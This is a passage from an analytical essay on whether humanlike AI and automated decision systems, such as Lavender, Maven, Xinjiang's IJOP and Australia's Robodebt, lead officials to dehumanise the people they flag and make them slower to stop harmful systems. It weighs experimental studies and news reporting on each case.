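A program that seems human could also change how people see one another. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, argue that when a machine appears to understand emotions, people see it as more like a human. They still think it has less of a mind than a person, so grouping it with people lowers their view of people. Psychologists call this assimilation, a shift in the judgement of one thing towards the judgement of another. Kim and McGill tested it in five preregistered online studies.

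| Study | People | What the researchers varied | How human other people seemed | How participants treated workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 | A robot that danced, or the same robot doing parkour | Not measured | Support for harsh working conditions was 3.04 out of 7 after the dancing robot and 2.64 after the other |
| 2 | 451 | The same videos, with or without a claim that the robot had X-ray and thermal vision | Without the claim, dehumanisation was higher after the dancing robot (3.32 and 2.99 out of 7); with it, lower (2.83 and 3.16) | Not measured |
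| 3 | 651 | An AI therapist, an AI that diagnoses illness, or a simple survey program | Dehumanisation was 3.12 after the therapist, 2.92 after the diagnostic AI and 2.86 after the survey program | Not measured |
| 4 | 280 | An article that described AI as good or bad at emotions | An average person scored 78 out of 100 after the favourable article and 83 after the other | 65% and 52% chose an Amazon gift card after reading about harsh conditions in its warehouses |
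| 5 | 331 | A customer-service AI that responds to emotions, or one that summarises a customer's details | A human operator scored 84 out of 100 and 88 | 37% and 50% donated a 25-cent bonus to the mental health of customer-service staff |

The differences are small but consistent. In the first study, both groups had equally favourable attitudes to people in general, so dislike does not seem to explain the harsher treatment. The second study helps rule out the idea that people simply look inferior beside an impressive machine. When the robot had powers that no human has, participants apparently treated it as a different kind of thing, and the dancing made other people seem more human.

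The evidence that seeing people as less human led to worse treatment is weaker. Kim and McGill propose that a more humanlike AI makes people seem less human, which in turn affects the final choice. In the fourth and fifth studies, this path accounted for less than a tenth of the total effect, so most of the effect must have come about in some other way. For example, someone who has just read an enthusiastic article about AI might warm to a technology company such as Amazon, and someone who has read that software will soothe angry customers might conclude that the staff need less help with their mental health.

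A related paper, *Blurring the Boundary between Consumers and Consumption Objects*, reports four studies in which people more inclined to see human qualities in objects also dehumanised other people more and supported dehumanising policies more strongly. Those findings are correlational, whereas Kim and McGill randomly assigned participants to see different machines.

The third study is the most relevant to fraud detection. The diagnostic AI seemed intelligent but not emotional, and it did not make people seem significantly less human than the simple survey program did. A program that only calculates scores should therefore not do so either. The effect would be more likely if the agency gave its staff a friendly assistant that discussed each claim in a sympathetic tone. Only mechanistic dehumanisation clearly increased in that study, so staff might begin to see claimants as cold and shallow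 but not as uncivilised.

### Automation bias

Staff who approve every flag may do so out of automation bias, the tendency to believe computers or follow their advice. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, explains that a computer's recommendations can seem rational or infallible, and that people may "rubber stamp" them because they lack the time, context or skills to judge each case. He adds that people may follow the advice to reduce their own responsibility. This makes automation bias hard to distinguish from moral disengagement, because a clerk who says "the computer flagged it" may be sincerely deferring to the program or making an excuse.

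The two explanations lead to different predictions about mistakes that favour the claimant. Suppose the program clears 50 obviously fraudulent claims. A clerk who trusts the computer too much should approve them, just as he approves the freezes, but one who approves the freezes because he thinks little of claimants doesn't have that reason to accept the clearances and might well question them.

Automation bias explains the clerk's behaviour better than the official's. The clerk sees one flag at a time and may have no reason to doubt it, but the official's auditors have told her in a memo that the program was wrong 800 times. If she still trusts the program after reading the memo, she is choosing its output over the judgement of people who have checked it.

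### Which researchers measured how human people seemed

In four of their five studies, Kim and McGill asked participants directly how human other people seemed to them, and the four studies in *Blurring the Boundary between Consumers and Consumption Objects* also measured how far people dehumanised others. Granulo and Caprioli studied objectification, which is nearly the same as dehumanisation. Lagios and colleagues asked supervisors whether they themselves felt like tools, not how they saw their subordinates. Rutchick's experiment, as Pacific Standard describes it, and the dice experiments by Köbis and colleagues show that people can behave worse at a distance or through a machine. Citing either as evidence of dehumanisation assumes that the victims seemed less human and, for the dice experiments, that there was a victim.

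The participants in the experiments were students, gig workers and online survey respondents. None of the studies tested people who build AI systems for a living or who decide whether to switch them off. Researchers could test the people who make that decision by giving fraud officials the same audit, with claim numbers in half of the copies and short descriptions of the families in the other half. They would then ask how human the claimants seemed and how guilty the officials would feel if the program kept running, and record which officials paused it.

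## How do military users of AI describe the people it selects?

Nobody has run that experiment on the officers who approve military targets, but some officers have talked about their work, and the most detailed accounts come from Israel. In 2023 and 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call, two publications that share their reporting, interviewed intelligence officers about the AI systems that the Israeli army used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

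### The Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli army used a system called the Gospel to find buildings to bomb and one called Lavender to find people. The Conversation reports that a former intelligence officer described the Gospel as "a mass assassination factory". But the military says the Gospel helps it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). By then, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets.

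*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) is based on the accounts of six officers who had used AI to choose people to kill. They said that the Lavender system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Frequently changing phones or addresses could raise the score. In the first weeks of the war, the system marked up to 37,000 people as suspects.

About two weeks into the war, analysts checked a sample of several hundred of these people by hand and found that Lavender was right about roughly 90% of them. The army then approved its general use. At the benefits agency, an audit that found one flag in ten was wrong would be a reason to pause the program, but the army treated the same error rate as a reason to rely on Lavender. If the rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. That figure may be too low, because the analysts checked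 only for affiliation with Hamas, and not everyone affiliated with Hamas is a fighter.

+972 Magazine reports that officers then spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to check that Lavender had picked a man. At that speed, a single officer could review all 37,000 people in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. One officer said that a human added nothing to the process except a "stamp of approval".

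The army often bombed these men at home, where their families were. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when the men arrived. Common Dreams quotes an officer as saying, "It's much easier to bomb a family's home." Commanders accepted in advance that a strike on a junior militant might kill 15 or 20 civilians, and they sometimes accepted more than 100 for a strike on a senior commander.

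The officers mostly describe low-ranking targets in terms of money and effort. One told Abraham that the army doesn't want to "waste expensive bombs on unimportant people", explaining why it used unguided bombs, which tend to bring down the whole building, on junior militants. Another said that when the target is a junior militant, "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it", and that officers therefore accepted the risk of killing the wrong person. A third said that the army treated mistakes "statistically". Like "800 cases", these phrases describe people by the resources needed to check or kill them rather than insulting them.

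### The Israeli military's account

The military denied much of this. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" that analysts use to cross-reference intelligence sources, not a list of people the military may attack. Under its directives, analysts must examine every target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. The military also said it assesses the likely harm to civilians before each strike and does not strike when that harm would be excessive.

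The military's and the officers' accounts are partly compatible, because the military was describing what its rules require and the officers were describing what they did. A rule can require an independent examination that in practice takes 20 seconds. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an analysis on a blog about international law, compares the system, as the military describes it, to a specialised search engine and asks what happens after its initial analysis.

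Other parts of the officers' accounts conflict with the military's denial. A score for how likely someone is to be a militant is a prediction, whatever the army calls the software that produces it, so either the officers were wrong about the scores or the denial is misleading. Nobody outside the army can inspect Lavender to find out which. Fortune (2024) could not verify the report, and all six officers spoke anonymously. Their accounts are still fairly credible, because the accounts agree on many details and the officers were describing their own part in the killing.

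### Do the officers' words explain what they did?

The words are weak evidence on their own. The officers spoke to a journalist months after the events and may have wanted to excuse themselves or to confess. They may have talked quite differently at work. "Unimportant" also has an ordinary military meaning, since a foot soldier matters less to the outcome of a war than a general does, and an officer could use it in that sense while still regarding the man as fully human. It is harder to explain in this way why the army accepted up to 20 civilian deaths, among the man's family and neighbours, to kill someone its own officers considered unimportant.

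Those in charge knew about the harm. They had measured the error rate before they approved the system, and they set the limits on civilian deaths themselves, so ignorance can't explain why they carried on.

They also had the power to stop. An individual analyst could do little more than reject a name, but commanders could change the rules. One officer told Abraham that after about a week they lowered the limit on civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant from 15 to five. That ruled out many strikes, because the whole family was at home. Then they raised the limit again. The mass bombing of junior militants in their homes later ended. One officer said the army mainly wanted to save bombs in case of a war with Hezbollah in Lebanon, and others partly credited American pressure. The Americans may well have been concerned for the civilians, so that concern could have had some effect from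 outside the army.

No account allows a comparison between two units that had the same list and rules but talked differently about the people on the list, one about "unimportant people" and the other about fathers and sons. The officers who later criticised the system had used it like everyone else.

Grief and anger are an obvious alternative explanation to dehumanisation. In *‘The machine did it coldly’*, the Guardian's report on the same six officers, McKernan and Davies (2024) quote one who said that everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October. This officer trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and said that "the machine did it coldly", which "made it easier".

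That remark could support either side. Lavender may have kept furious people from choosing victims in revenge. Or, as Bandura's theory would predict, it may have let them kill without the distress they would have felt if they had chosen each man themselves.

### Maven and the war on Iran

The United States went to war with Iran alongside Israel on 28 February 2026 and used AI to find targets on a much larger scale than before. Its main system was Maven. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the Pentagon launched it in 2017 as a narrow experiment to help analysts who were "drowning in imagery" from drones. The current version, the Maven Smart System, runs on Palantir software and combines data from satellites, drones, other sensors and intelligence reports.

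The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that Maven suggested targets in Iran, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The American version relied partly on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior officials said the software also helped to choose the weapons. But Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes that a few weeks into the war, it was still unclear exactly how the military was using the software.

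American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times as many as would have been possible before Maven, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. That is about one every 86 seconds, though officers could have spent longer on each because many people worked at once and much of the list was ready before the war. After a month the total was 13,000, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). O'Connor quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, as saying that operators have very little time to check that a target is legitimate.

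Official descriptions of the system rarely mention people. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, said that AI tools "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds" so that leaders can "cut through the noise". He added that humans would always decide what to shoot. The Pentagon's database gives each potential target a "basic encyclopedia" number, much as a benefits agency numbers its claims. Most of these targets are places, and giving a missile launcher a number does not dehumanise anyone. The problem arises when people are at the place and the entry does not mention them.

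Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, was openly hostile, calling Iran's leaders "terrorist cowards" and alleging that they fired missiles from schools and hospitals. The allegation is what Bandura calls attribution of blame, because it makes the Iranians responsible for any harm to the people inside. He also portrays them as schemers who deserve punishment, which implies that they have minds. Cooper's language sounds far less aggressive than Hegseth's but fits mechanistic dehumanisation better.

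An earlier strike shows how little a detection may reveal about the people involved. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to Barakat, the only survivor, the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. They had bought coffee on the road and were eating pumpkin seeds. The attack killed his two friends and took off his right arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

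Nothing in this account suggests that the commander thought of the three men as less than human. He was in the middle of a dangerous raid and had just learned of an unknown vehicle nearby. He may simply have believed they were enemy fighters.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. Iranian state media put the number at 182.

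The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base and had once been part of the same compound. By 2016, a wall separated the two and the school had its own entrances. The American target list was out of date. One person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the building was on the list as a factory.

Officers had been warned that such entries might be wrong. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, reports for CNN that the targeting databases carried warnings about old intelligence, but senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". Yuan (2026), retelling CNN's findings in more detail for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, writes that Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, so analysts had time to update only the high-priority ones, such as missile launchers and aircraft. They left many lower-priority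 targets unchecked, some with information ten years old. A separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the school, but they never reached the database, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Both militaries therefore seem to have checked the less important targets least carefully, even though a mistake about a minor target can kill just as many civilians as one about a major target. Checking minor targets less would make sense if the only risk were wasting a bomb, since little is lost by wasting one on a minor target.

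The commanders' conduct is closer to avoiding questions whose answers might be unwelcome, a habit Bandura also described, than to dehumanisation. Nobody in these accounts described the children, in degrading terms or otherwise. The commanders knew that the information was old, but there is no evidence that they knew the building was a school.

It is also unclear how much AI was to blame. Investigators looked into whether AI models or other software had caused the error, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that the building had probably been on a list for years, because the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades. Another former official, cited by KTNV, blamed Hegseth's emphasis on "lethality over legality" and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian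 harm. AI may have contributed mainly by speeding up strikes, because a military that can strike 1,000 targets in a day has to check them all beforehand.

The response to the strike is more relevant to a stop decision. Within a week, two stages of review had indicated that American forces were responsible. Cohen's sources said that the usual third stage, a full study of the intelligence, had not begun by early July. They also said that only a handful of officers could see the investigators' findings, although commanders were still launching strikes and could have used the findings to avoid mistakes. An American official replied that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage and that the failures went back years.

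Fear for careers may explain the delay better than indifference to the victims. A year earlier, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which normally does the third-stage review, had contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had destroyed Iran's nuclear capabilities. Its director later lost his job. An officer who remembered that could have felt terrible about the children and still not asked for the review. AP (2026) noted that there was still no final accounting more than 120 days after the strike. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

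The strike did not lead to any reported pause in the use of Maven either. In March, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Hudson (2026) objects that after grave harm to civilians, no rule requires the military to pause, commission an independent audit and account publicly for what happened.

### Why American leaders called off strikes

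In June, Trump cancelled a round of airstrikes on Iran and said that a deal had been approved, FOX 11 Los Angeles reported. In July, he approved a new strike plan every afternoon for two weeks, but on Friday 24 July he received a similar plan and told the military not to carry it out. He told reporters that the "smarter strategy" was to make a deal, according to Axios' *Trump ordered military not to conduct strikes in Iran Friday* (2026).

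Two days later, Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026) reported that Cooper had told him the bombing around the Strait of Hormuz had reached the limit of its effectiveness and the designated targets were mostly exhausted. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had warned him of a shortage of the missiles that protect American forces from air attack. Alhurra's *Seventy-Eight Hours to Stand Down* attributes the halt of a planned air campaign to allied pressure and last-minute diplomacy.

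None of these accounts gives harm to civilians as a reason for stopping. Trump and his advisers may have considered it in private, and officials often prefer to defend a decision on practical grounds. Still, the stated reasons resemble the Israeli officer's explanation that the army stopped bombing junior militants to save bombs. In both wars, leaders were able to stop when continuing took too many resources or became pointless. But they were deciding whether to bomb, not whether to keep using the software that supplied the targets.

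### The case that systematic killing erodes restraint

Neil Renic, a researcher on military technology, and Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, think the main danger is the system rather than the attitudes of the people who work in it. Their paper, *Crimes of Dispassion*, discusses autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. They accept that all armies are systematic to some degree and that the laws of war are a system too, but they worry about "intensified systematization", in which classifying, calculating and optimising become the main concerns.

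They argue that this damages the standing of both the target and the killer. A system sorts people into broad categories and hides individual differences, including those that would show a particular man should not die. Their historical example is Herbert Kitchener's campaign in the Second Boer War, which the British organised like a sporting shoot, with a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded. Those who kill lose some of their capacity to make moral choices and become parts of a process that somebody else designed and whose effects they may never see.

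In *Inhuman-in-the-loop*, Renic and Schwarz apply Kelman's three processes of authorisation, routinisation and dehumanisation to the Gospel. Operators are unlikely to know what data the system has learned from or how often it is wrong, so they have little basis for challenging its authority. Approving target after target also becomes routine. Renic and Schwarz add that dehumanisation can degrade those who kill as well as their victims.

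Renic and Schwarz conclude that keeping a human in the process isn't enough if that person has no time or inclination to question it. The 20-second checks fit this conclusion well. But the argument would be more convincing if they could separate the effects of the software from those of the policy. They say that Israel had rejected a more restrictive approach to targeting, and an army that accepts 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant might kill many people even with paper lists. They reply that a more restrained army would still face the pressures of speed and scale.

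There is little evidence to test the claim that AI targeting is more humane. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early American use of Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose when Maven was introduced, with no sign that it had made strikes less harmful. This counts against the claim, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, because other things about a war can change in the same period.

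Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organisations that wants to ban autonomous weapons, makes a related argument about "digital dehumanisation", warning that such weapons reduce people "to data points". On this view, treating someone as data is wrong even if the machine never makes a mistake. Renic and Schwarz cite a similar argument by the legal scholar Christof Heyns, who wrote that people facing an autonomous weapon cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity because they face only a machine. An autonomous weapon could not have responded to the villagers at My Lai as Hugh Thompson did, though most of the soldiers there did not respond that way either.

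If the argument from dignity is right, killing people by algorithm would be wrong even if it made operators more careful. Because the argument doesn't depend on psychology, we can't use it to work out whether operators become slower to stop harmful systems.

### Replies from defenders of the technology

Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international law, replies that critics compare autonomous weapons with an ideal soldier who doesn't exist. He says real soldiers are frightened, tired and biased, and dehumanise their enemies even without software. He also argues that the weapons carry out rules written by people and don't make decisions themselves. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, adds that a machine can operate without the anger and frustration that lead soldiers to commit atrocities.

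Renic and Schwarz agree that people commit terrible crimes out of rage and hatred, but they think some of the worst killing was cold and orderly, and they expect autonomous weapons to make that kind easier. They also object that nobody has written all of an AI system's rules, because it learns from data. Both sides could be right about different atrocities. Software might have prevented a massacre by furious soldiers in one village, and might also let calm officers approve many more deaths from an office.

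Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on reducing civilian harm, is most concerned with whether anyone checks the results afterwards, and less with whether a person or a machine decides. He told O'Connor that in his experience civilians often die because of false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. He says militaries rarely ask for software that helps prevent civilian harm, so they don't get it.

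The stress that Bandura noted among American drone operators suggests that killing through a screen does not always make people indifferent. Some people who kill suffer moral injury, a lasting distress at having violated their own moral standards. Cappuccio and colleagues, whom Renic and Schwarz cite, recommend autonomous weapons as a way to spare soldiers this distress. They assume that soldiers who kill by other means often feel it.

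Crimes of Dispassion opens with an older case, that of Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who had a relatively minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima. He later suffered immense guilt and became a psychiatric patient. Distance and a small role didn't protect him from guilt, but the guilt came too late to restrain anyone during the bombing.

A drone crew can watch the same man for hours and see who comes to his door, whereas the officers who used Lavender had a name, a score and about 20 seconds to decide. If crews feel close to their targets because they watch them, AI that does the watching could remove the distress, and with it a reason to stop. This is an inference, as no study described here has compared drone crews with people who approve targets from a list.

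### Surveys in the United States and Israel

Claims that drones and autonomous weapons win support by dehumanising their targets "have not been empirically tested", the political scientist Paul Lushenko writes in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (2025). He and his co-authors had found some indirect evidence in two earlier surveys, which varied details about the target of an American drone strike, such as his skin colour, location and gender role. Changing these details made little difference to public support, but support was highest among people who received none of them.

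This resembles Rai and colleagues' finding that people were more willing to hurt "a man" for money than to hurt John, but it may have another explanation. People who know nothing about a target may picture someone who is obviously a terrorist, while any added detail could make them wonder whether the military has the right person.

Lushenko and his co-authors then ran a more direct test with representative samples of Americans and Israelis. They described the target in words or showed it in pictures, and they varied whether a human operator or a machine had the authority to decide. Comparing words with pictures is meant to separate animalistic dehumanisation, which Lushenko associates with hostile words, from mechanistic dehumanisation, which he associates with the view through a weapon's optics. He expected the pictures to have the larger effect on support.

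The essay gives these predictions but no results. The design could still isolate the effect of how a target is described, which the reporting on Lavender and Maven cannot do because those systems combine impersonal description with speed and delegation to software. Lushenko's team can change how the target appears while the same person or machine makes the decision. The comparison of words with pictures is harder to interpret, because it changes both the medium and the kind of dehumanisation. The respondents are also members of the public, whose approval may affect what a government thinks it can get away with, but who don't have to work through a list of names under time pressure.

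## How do surveillance and welfare agencies describe the people they flag?

Armies publish very little about who approved a target and what those people knew. Surveillance agencies are just as secretive, although leaked documents show how officials in Xinjiang, China, described the people their software flagged. The best evidence comes from welfare agencies. In Australia and the Netherlands, they wrongly demanded money from so many people that public inquiries later questioned ministers and civil servants.

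### The surveillance platform in Xinjiang

From late 2016, the Chinese government detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang, perhaps a million in camps for political indoctrination. Officials decided whom to investigate using the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) is based on a copy of the phone app that police and other officials use to communicate with the platform. Human Rights Watch had a German security company reverse-engineer the app to find out what it prompts officials to record.

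The app collects details as small as the colour of a person's car. The platform flags people who use a phone registered to somebody else, leave their home district without permission or consume more electricity than normal. Using WhatsApp also counts as suspicious, as does frequently avoiding the front door. Human Rights Watch found that many, perhaps most, of these signs have no clear connection to terrorism.

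Officials call the platform and the region's checkpoints a series of "filters" or "sieves". These terms are consistent with mechanistic dehumanisation, because a sieve sorts material. But they are weak evidence of it on their own, since an airport manager might talk about filtering passengers without thinking any less of them.

Human Rights Watch could not log in to the app, so it could see what the app requires officials to do but not what happened to the people it flagged. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) later obtained leaked bulletins that partly fill this gap. In one week of June 2017, the platform produced 24,412 names. Officials sent 15,683 of these people to camps and formally arrested another 706, together about two-thirds of those named.

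According to the bulletin, the rest had not been detained because officials could not find some of them, others had died while someone else kept using their identity cards, and some students and government employees were "difficult to handle". The reasons ICIJ reports do not include the police investigating someone and finding him harmless.

### Patients, weeds and harvests

Officials often described the detainees as ill. Radio Free Asia's *Xinjiang Political ‘Re-Education Camps’ Treat Uyghurs ‘Infected by Religious Extremism’* translates a recording that the Communist Party's Youth League issued for young Uyghurs in October 2017. The speaker compares the camps to hospitals for people "infected by an ideological illness" and admits that some of these people had committed no crime.

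*'Absolutely No Mercy'* (Ramzy and Buckley, 2019) describes a classified script for officials to use with students who came home from university and found their parents gone. Officials were to tell the students that their relatives were not criminals but had a "virus" in their thinking.

The comparison with weeds is less well documented than the disease language, which appears in several official texts. NextDraft's *Rounding Up* quotes a New Yorker article in which one police chief recalled a Party member explaining that you can't pull up the weeds among the crops one by one, so you have to spray them all.

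Calling someone a patient could weaken restraint as much as calling him a weed, even though it sounds kinder. It presents detention as treatment, which is euphemistic labelling in Bandura's scheme. It also treats a Uyghur's beliefs as symptoms that nobody has to answer, which denies him reason, as animalistic dehumanisation does. According to the recording, a patient who seems to have recovered can always relapse, so an official who believed it would never think it safe to stop. Samuel (2018) reports that the government used this kind of language to defend long detentions and arrest quotas, which in one township came to 40% of the population.

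Chen Quanguo, the party secretary of Xinjiang, described people as a quantity when he ordered officials to "round up everyone who should be rounded up". Ramzy and Buckley note that the party had previously used the same Chinese phrase about collecting taxes and measuring harvests.

The recording and the script were for detainees' relatives and other young Uyghurs, so they may show what the authorities wanted families to believe rather than how officials saw the detainees. But President Xi Jinping used similar language in private in 2014, after deadly attacks by Uyghur militants, when he told officials that people captured by religious extremism "lose their humanity and murder without blinking an eye". In the same series of speeches, he told them not to discriminate against Uyghurs and rejected proposals to eliminate Islam in China.

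The Chinese government denies most of this. Its embassy in London called the documents leaked to ICIJ "pure fabrication and fake news". It said that there were no detention camps, that the centres taught Mandarin, law and job skills, that trainees could go home regularly, and that Xinjiang had not had a terrorist incident for three years. But under the leaked manual, staff must double-lock the dormitory doors and prevent escapes, and the specialists ICIJ consulted judged the documents authentic.

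### An official who let 7,000 people go

The officials who carried out these orders had good reason to fear punishment, so a policeman could have detained everyone on his list even if he pitied them. In 2017 the party opened more than 12,000 investigations into members in Xinjiang for failings in the "fight against separatism", over 20 times as many as the year before. Radio Free Asia's *Nearly Half of Residents of Uyghur-Majority Village in Xinjiang Held* reports that some officials who missed their detention quotas ended up in the camps themselves. The app also scores officials on how well they complete their tasks.

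Wang Yongzhi, who ran Yarkand county, built two large detention centres and put 20,000 people in them. He later defied his superiors by quietly ordering the release of more than 7,000. The party removed and prosecuted him, and officials across Xinjiang had to listen to his confession.

Wang's recorded reasons don't fit Bandura's theory well. At a public rally, he had urged party members to "wipe them out completely". In the confession, he said he had believed that rounding up so many people would "fan conflict and deepen resentment". He had also worried that his county would miss its economic targets with so many workers locked up, and that he would not be promoted as a result. He may have felt some sympathy, since he had encouraged officials to read the Quran to understand Uyghur traditions better. But none of the reasons Ramzy and Buckley quote is about the detainees' suffering.

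A confession like this is poor evidence of motive, because Wang may have signed it under duress and the party had good reason to make him look selfish. But he did reverse a harm he was personally carrying out. His public language gave no sign that he would, since he had spoken about the victims as harshly as anyone.

The camps have since closed, but the repression has continued. Grose, in *The Patient Labor of Assimilation*, finds that long prison sentences have replaced short internment. The Associated Press obtained a leaked recording of a public meeting in Kashgar where residents learned they could be detained for listening to certain Uyghur songs. Closing one part of a system is barely a decision to stop it if the same people remain locked up elsewhere.

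### "Prime, but with human beings"

In April 2025, Todd Lyons, the acting director of the US immigration enforcement agency ICE, spoke at a border security trade fair in Phoenix. *ICE director envisions Amazon-like mass deportation system* (MacDonald-Evoy, 2025) reports that Lyons wanted trucks to round up immigrants the way Amazon's trucks deliver parcels. He said the process should be "like (Amazon) Prime, but with human beings". He also suggested that AI could help "free up bed space" and "fill up airplanes", according to the Washington Examiner's *Acting ICE Director Lyons wants to see deportation process 'like Prime'*.

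Lyons's remarks are close to a textbook example of mechanistic dehumanisation. He treated immigrants as parcels in his comparison and as occupied beds and empty seats in his plans for AI, though he did not insult them.

Lyons later said reports had left out his main point, that Amazon deals with boxes and ICE with human beings. The words "but with human beings" allow that reading. He might have meant that ICE had a harder job than Amazon and needed to be just as well organised. Officials also defend the arrests by their results. In OPB's *Border czar promises 'mass deportations are coming' to fulfill Trump's promises* (2026), they credit ICE with a fall in the number of people caught crossing the border from Mexico.

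ICE was already buying software of the kind he had in mind. In the same month as the speech, it gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, short for Immigration Lifecycle Operating System. ICE wanted the software to help it choose whom to arrest and track who had left the country. ICE agents have also used a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to identify people by their faces.

There is no evidence that Lyons's way of talking affected a decision to stop anything. He was describing how fast he wanted deportations to go, not responding to a report of mistakes. The government he worked for had also promised mass deportations, so he would have had to pursue speed whatever he thought of immigrants. It would be more informative to know how ICE managers talk and act after their software flags an American citizen by mistake.

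### Robodebt's arithmetic

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. A computer compared two sets of records and did a simple division, without using AI, and the result was often badly wrong.

In an invented example with simplified rules, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar above A$200 that the recipient earns in that fortnight. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, or A$26,000 in total, and then loses her job. She earns nothing for the remaining 13 fortnights and correctly receives the full benefit in each.

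The tax office knows only that she earned A$26,000 that year. Robodebt would spread this evenly over 26 fortnights, so that she seemed to have earned A$1,000 in each, including those when she was out of work. At that income, her benefit would have been A$400 lower each fortnight. The system would calculate that the agency had overpaid her by A$400 in each of 13 fortnights and that she owed A$5,200, when in fact she owes nothing.

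This method, called income averaging, works for someone who earns the same amount all year. But many people claim benefits because their earnings have stopped or are irregular. To clear a false debt, they had to produce payslips or bank records from as far back as the financial year 2010–11. A later public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found that the government's use of averaging was inaccurate and unlawful.

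The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government recovered over A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

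### Five years of warnings

The official in the invented benefits agency had one memo from her auditors. Robodebt's managers had years of warnings, from several directions.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advise that averaging, used in this way, would not fit the law |
| 2015 | The minister for social services puts the scheme forward as a budget measure, and a pilot begins |
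| 2017 | Tribunal members reject debts based on averaging, and the national ombudsman criticises how the scheme treats people but does not rule on whether it is legal |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm advises in a draft that averaging is not lawful, and the department never has the advice finalised |
| September 2019 | The solicitor-general, the government's senior legal adviser, concludes that averaging is unlawful |
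| November 2019 | The government stops relying on averaging, and the Federal Court declares a debt based on it invalid |

The people who received these warnings can't use ignorance as an excuse, though not everyone involved saw all of them. The department also avoided chances to learn more. It could have appealed the tribunal's decisions to a higher and more public level of the tribunal, but it let them stand and went on averaging other people's incomes.

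Ministers had the power to stop the scheme and eventually did so, about two months after the solicitor-general's advice and nearly five years after the first legal warning.

Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the preface to the commission's report, in which the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found it remarkable "how little interest there seems to have been" in making sure the scheme was legal. She also remarked on how little thought people had given to its effect on recipients, and on how far public servants had gone to oblige ministers. The lack of thought about recipients suggests indifference to them. The efforts to oblige ministers suggest ambition or fear of superiors, and officials with either motive might have done the same to people they respected.

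### Cheats, customers and recipients

In public, ministers mostly talked about welfare recipients as possible cheats. Scott Morrison, the minister who put the scheme forward, wanted "a strong welfare cop on the beat". On television in December 2016, Alan Tudge, a later minister, warned people with debts that "we'll find you, we'll track you down". Both remarks came before most of the harm, and neither likens anyone to an object or an animal.

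The commission did find a more impersonal attitude behind the policy. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces a passage in which Holmes contrasts two views of welfare. One is that many citizens will need income support at some time in their lives. The other is that recipients are a drag on the economy and a budget item to cut by any available means. She thought Robodebt was an example of the second.

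She blamed politicians more than officials for this attitude. Her preface, quoted in Power to Persuade's *Governments of Australia, consider this your debt notice*, calls hostility to welfare "easy populism" and says it is not "confined to one side of politics". If she was right, officials could have picked up their contempt from the news rather than developing it on the job.

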